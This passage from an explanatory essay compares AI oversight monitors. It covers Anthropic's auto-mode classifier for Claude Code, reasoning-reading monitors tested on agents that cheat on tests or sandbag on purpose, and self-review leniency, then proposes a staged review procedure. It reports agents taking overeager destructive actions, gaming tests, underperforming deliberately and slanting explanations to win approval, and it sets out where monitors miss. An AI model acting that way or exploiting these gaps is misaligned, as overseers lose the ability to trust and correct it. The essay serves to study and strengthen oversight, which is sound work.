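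Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs, which made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for either test, and because it added the messages and the tool outputs together, the comparison can't show which of them made the classifier worse. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the classifier, but only the second explanation involves contextual bias.

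A later evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs gives little evidence that hiding tool outputs works. None of its 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

### Errors over consent and missing context

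Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier had too little information about the user's systems. These problems need different remedies.

Ambiguous intent seems to cause most of the misses. In the majority of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Like the suspect's print, the user's request can bias the judgment but is also needed to make it, and removing the request led to the wrongful blocks in the commands-only test. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

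Other errors occur because the program removes information the classifier needs. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a list or made it up. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar problem with commands that delete whatever folder a variable refers to. If the classifier's input doesn't show where the variable got its value, the classifier blocks the command, even if the folder is a harmless temporary one. The agent can then try again with the folder's full path in place of the variable.

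Missing context can also make the classifier too lenient. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier assumes a code repository is private unless it has evidence otherwise. If the agent runs a command to check, the result is a tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive, so it might let the agent put confidential files in a public repository. The classifier may also lose a user's early instruction, such as "don't push", if Claude Code later shortens a long conversation.

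When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's request, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still tell that an agent chose it.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts without restoring the raw tool outputs. Before a command that would discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and reports the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a push would send code to a public, private or trusted destination. The agent doesn't choose or word these facts, so it can't slant them. Similarly, a forensic case manager might tell an examiner that a print came from a curved surface without handing over the police file.

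The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after changes of this kind. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. The changes also included new rules about handling data, so the added context may not explain all of the improvement. The 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, because the attacks were deliberate and the 52 overeager actions were not.

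### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Several experiments suggest that hiding the agent's reasoning from the overseer makes misconduct harder to detect. They measure detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on computer tasks, for example by submitting programs that passed the tests without doing the work. GPT-5.4 scored each run for suspiciousness, once with the agent's commentary and reasoning and once with only its actions and the tool outputs. Removing the commentary and reasoning lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.92. The drop was larger at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, where the share of cheating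 runs caught fell from 82% to 44%.

The experiment probably doesn't give a clean estimate of what reasoning contributes. The 2,352 honest runs have the same average score in both comparisons, so it seems that reasoning was removed only from the cheating runs. Removing it from the honest runs too might have raised or lowered their scores. Bercovich and colleagues had also told the agents to look for ways around the tests, which may have made the reasoning more explicit about cheating.

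Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined several public datasets of this kind of cheating and found that the effect of removing reasoning depended on the judge:

| Source | Judge | AUC with reasoning | AUC without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Quan and colleagues | Qwen Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 |
| Quan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 |

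The smallest judge improved when it had less to read. The reasoning may have misled it, or the transcripts may have been too long for it to handle. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

How much a monitor gains from seeing an agent's reasoning also depends on the type of misconduct. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 records of agents at work, publicly released 7,179 of them, and tested monitors on those that people had reviewed. Access to reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, but made little difference to detecting cheating. METR's explanation is that cheating leaves traces in the agent's code, while an agent that fails on purpose can look like one that isn't good enough. However, METR had instructed models to do most of the sandbagging and to keep it out of their visible work, which makes access to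 their reasoning especially valuable.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence from two models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. It reports that monitors that read only actions scored much lower than those that read reasoning.

### How both findings can hold

Anthropic's result and these experiments mostly concern different failures. An overeager agent has no hostile plan for its reasoning to reveal. It believes the user wants the branches deleted, so an overseer that reads its reasoning sees a sincere argument for the wrong decision. An agent that cheats on a test or fails on purpose, however, may know that it is departing from the task, and its reasoning can contain the best evidence of that.

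The experiments also removed different information. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning, they kept its tool outputs, whereas Anthropic's classifier receives neither. Nobody appears to have published a test that adds each separately for both overeager actions and deliberate misconduct.

A monitor that flags runs for later review can tolerate more false alarms than one that interrupts work. At a 5% false alarm rate, 10,000 harmless items would produce 500 false alarms, while at the auto mode classifier's 0.4% they would produce 40. The 5% also applies to whole runs and the 0.4% to single actions. Better detection at the 5% rate therefore doesn't show that reading the reasoning would help at 0.4%.

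Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. Monitoring actions may catch an agent that breaks a rule while concealing its intentions. If the actions look harmless, the agent's reasoning may still reveal a bad intention. A company could have one overseer approve actions without seeing the reasoning, and another review whole sessions with the reasoning included.

### Leniency towards one's own actions

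Some developers use the same model as agent and overseer, for example to review code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the review more lenient. Unlike self-preference between competing texts, this leniency can be measured on a single action. Ten models rated the same action both when it appeared in the user's message in a new request and when it appeared as something the model itself had just written or done.

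In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software problems and rated whether they were correct. A standard set of software tests determined which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated the fixes in a new request, its ratings separated good fixes from bad ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared as its own earlier message, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same message. Ratings rose mainly for fixes that didn't work. An AUC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that only reads the code, so the size of the drop may not carry over to harder material, but drops were common across models and tasks.

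Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new request and 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by no more than half a point out of ten, compared with other labels. Labels also had a small effect in the experiment with story ideas, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Ratings shifted much more when the layout of the conversation implied that the model had taken the action itself.

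Khullar and colleagues say that developers can avoid the problem by copying the action into a new context, which means processing some text again. The bias is harder to notice than to fix, because it was much weaker when a model judged someone else's work. Claude Sonnet 4's AUC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes in the layouts that had lowered GPT-5's own AUC. A developer who checks such an overseer with seeded actions from people or another model could therefore miss the bias. To reveal it, the check has to include actions that the overseer's own model has just generated, in the same layout as real ones.

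### Where the forensic comparison fails

Unlike a crime-scene trace, an agent's text may be an attempt to get the overseer's approval. After a block, the agent may also write a new explanation in response to the overseer's reason. A threatening note may bias a handwriting expert, but its author wrote it to frighten the victim. People do sometimes disguise their handwriting, but they can't revise a note already in evidence to address the examiner's objections.

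An agent can mislead its overseer without setting out to deceive it. An overeager agent, for example, defends its plan because it has misunderstood the user. Training can also have this effect unintentionally. If agents earn higher rewards when an overseer reads their explanations and approves their actions, training can favour explanations that win approval whether or not they are accurate.

For the same reason, an agent's reasoning may become less useful as evidence over time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, notes that models that misbehave often say so explicitly in their reasoning, but warns that future models may have incentives to hide their misbehavior. An agent's reasoning is more like a suspect's statement, which can contain a confession or a false alibi, than a fingerprint, which is no less informative once laboratories start examining fingerprints. Most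 of the legal psychologists in the child abuse exercise left the suspect's statement until last.

### Actions first, explanation second

A developer could treat the agent's explanation the same way, adapting LSU's rule that a first analysis comes before the biasing material and limits later changes:

1. In one call, the overseer reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and any facts that a trusted program supplies. It gives a verdict and a reason, which the program saves.
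2. In a new call, the overseer reads the same material together with the agent's explanation and reasoning, and gives a second verdict.
3. The program logs both verdicts and the passage that the overseer cites for any change.
4. The agent's text can turn an approval into a block. It can turn a block into an approval only if something other than the agent's word confirms what it says.

This is how an (invented) log for the news company's agent might look:

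| Action | First verdict | What the agent's text adds | Second verdict | Program's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder "march" | Block, because the user named no folder | The agent says the folder contains only old drafts | Allow | Finds published summaries in the folder and keeps the block |
| Delete a temporary folder | Block, because its origin is unclear | The agent says it created the folder in this session | Allow | Confirms this from the system's own record and allows the deletion |
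| Submit a test report | Allow | The reasoning mentions inventing two of the results | Block | Blocks the report and alerts a person |

In the first two cases, the program uses the explanation to choose what to check, then decides based on the result. If it can't confirm a claim, it can ask the user. The third action looks harmless on its own, so the second call must also cover actions that the first one allowed. Reading the reasoning for every action adds cost and delay, so for actions that are easy to reverse, the company could act on the first verdict and run the second call afterwards.

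No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure. The auto mode classifier's two stages don't test it, because both read the same material. The most similar method is extract-and-evaluate, in which one step selects evidence from the transcript and another judges it. Quan and colleagues cite work showing that this method can outperform a monitor that reads the whole transcript, but it doesn't require a verdict on the actions before the agent's account is seen.

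A useful trial would compare the staged procedure with an overseer that reads only actions and one that reads everything at once, with all three set to the same rate of wrongful blocks. It should include both overeager actions and deliberate misconduct, since the value of reading the agent's reasoning seems to differ between them. Repeating the first call, still without the agent's explanation, would show how many verdicts change by chance. Researchers could then use the log to see how many more change once the overseer reads the explanation, and people who know the correct answers could count how many of those changes are improvements.
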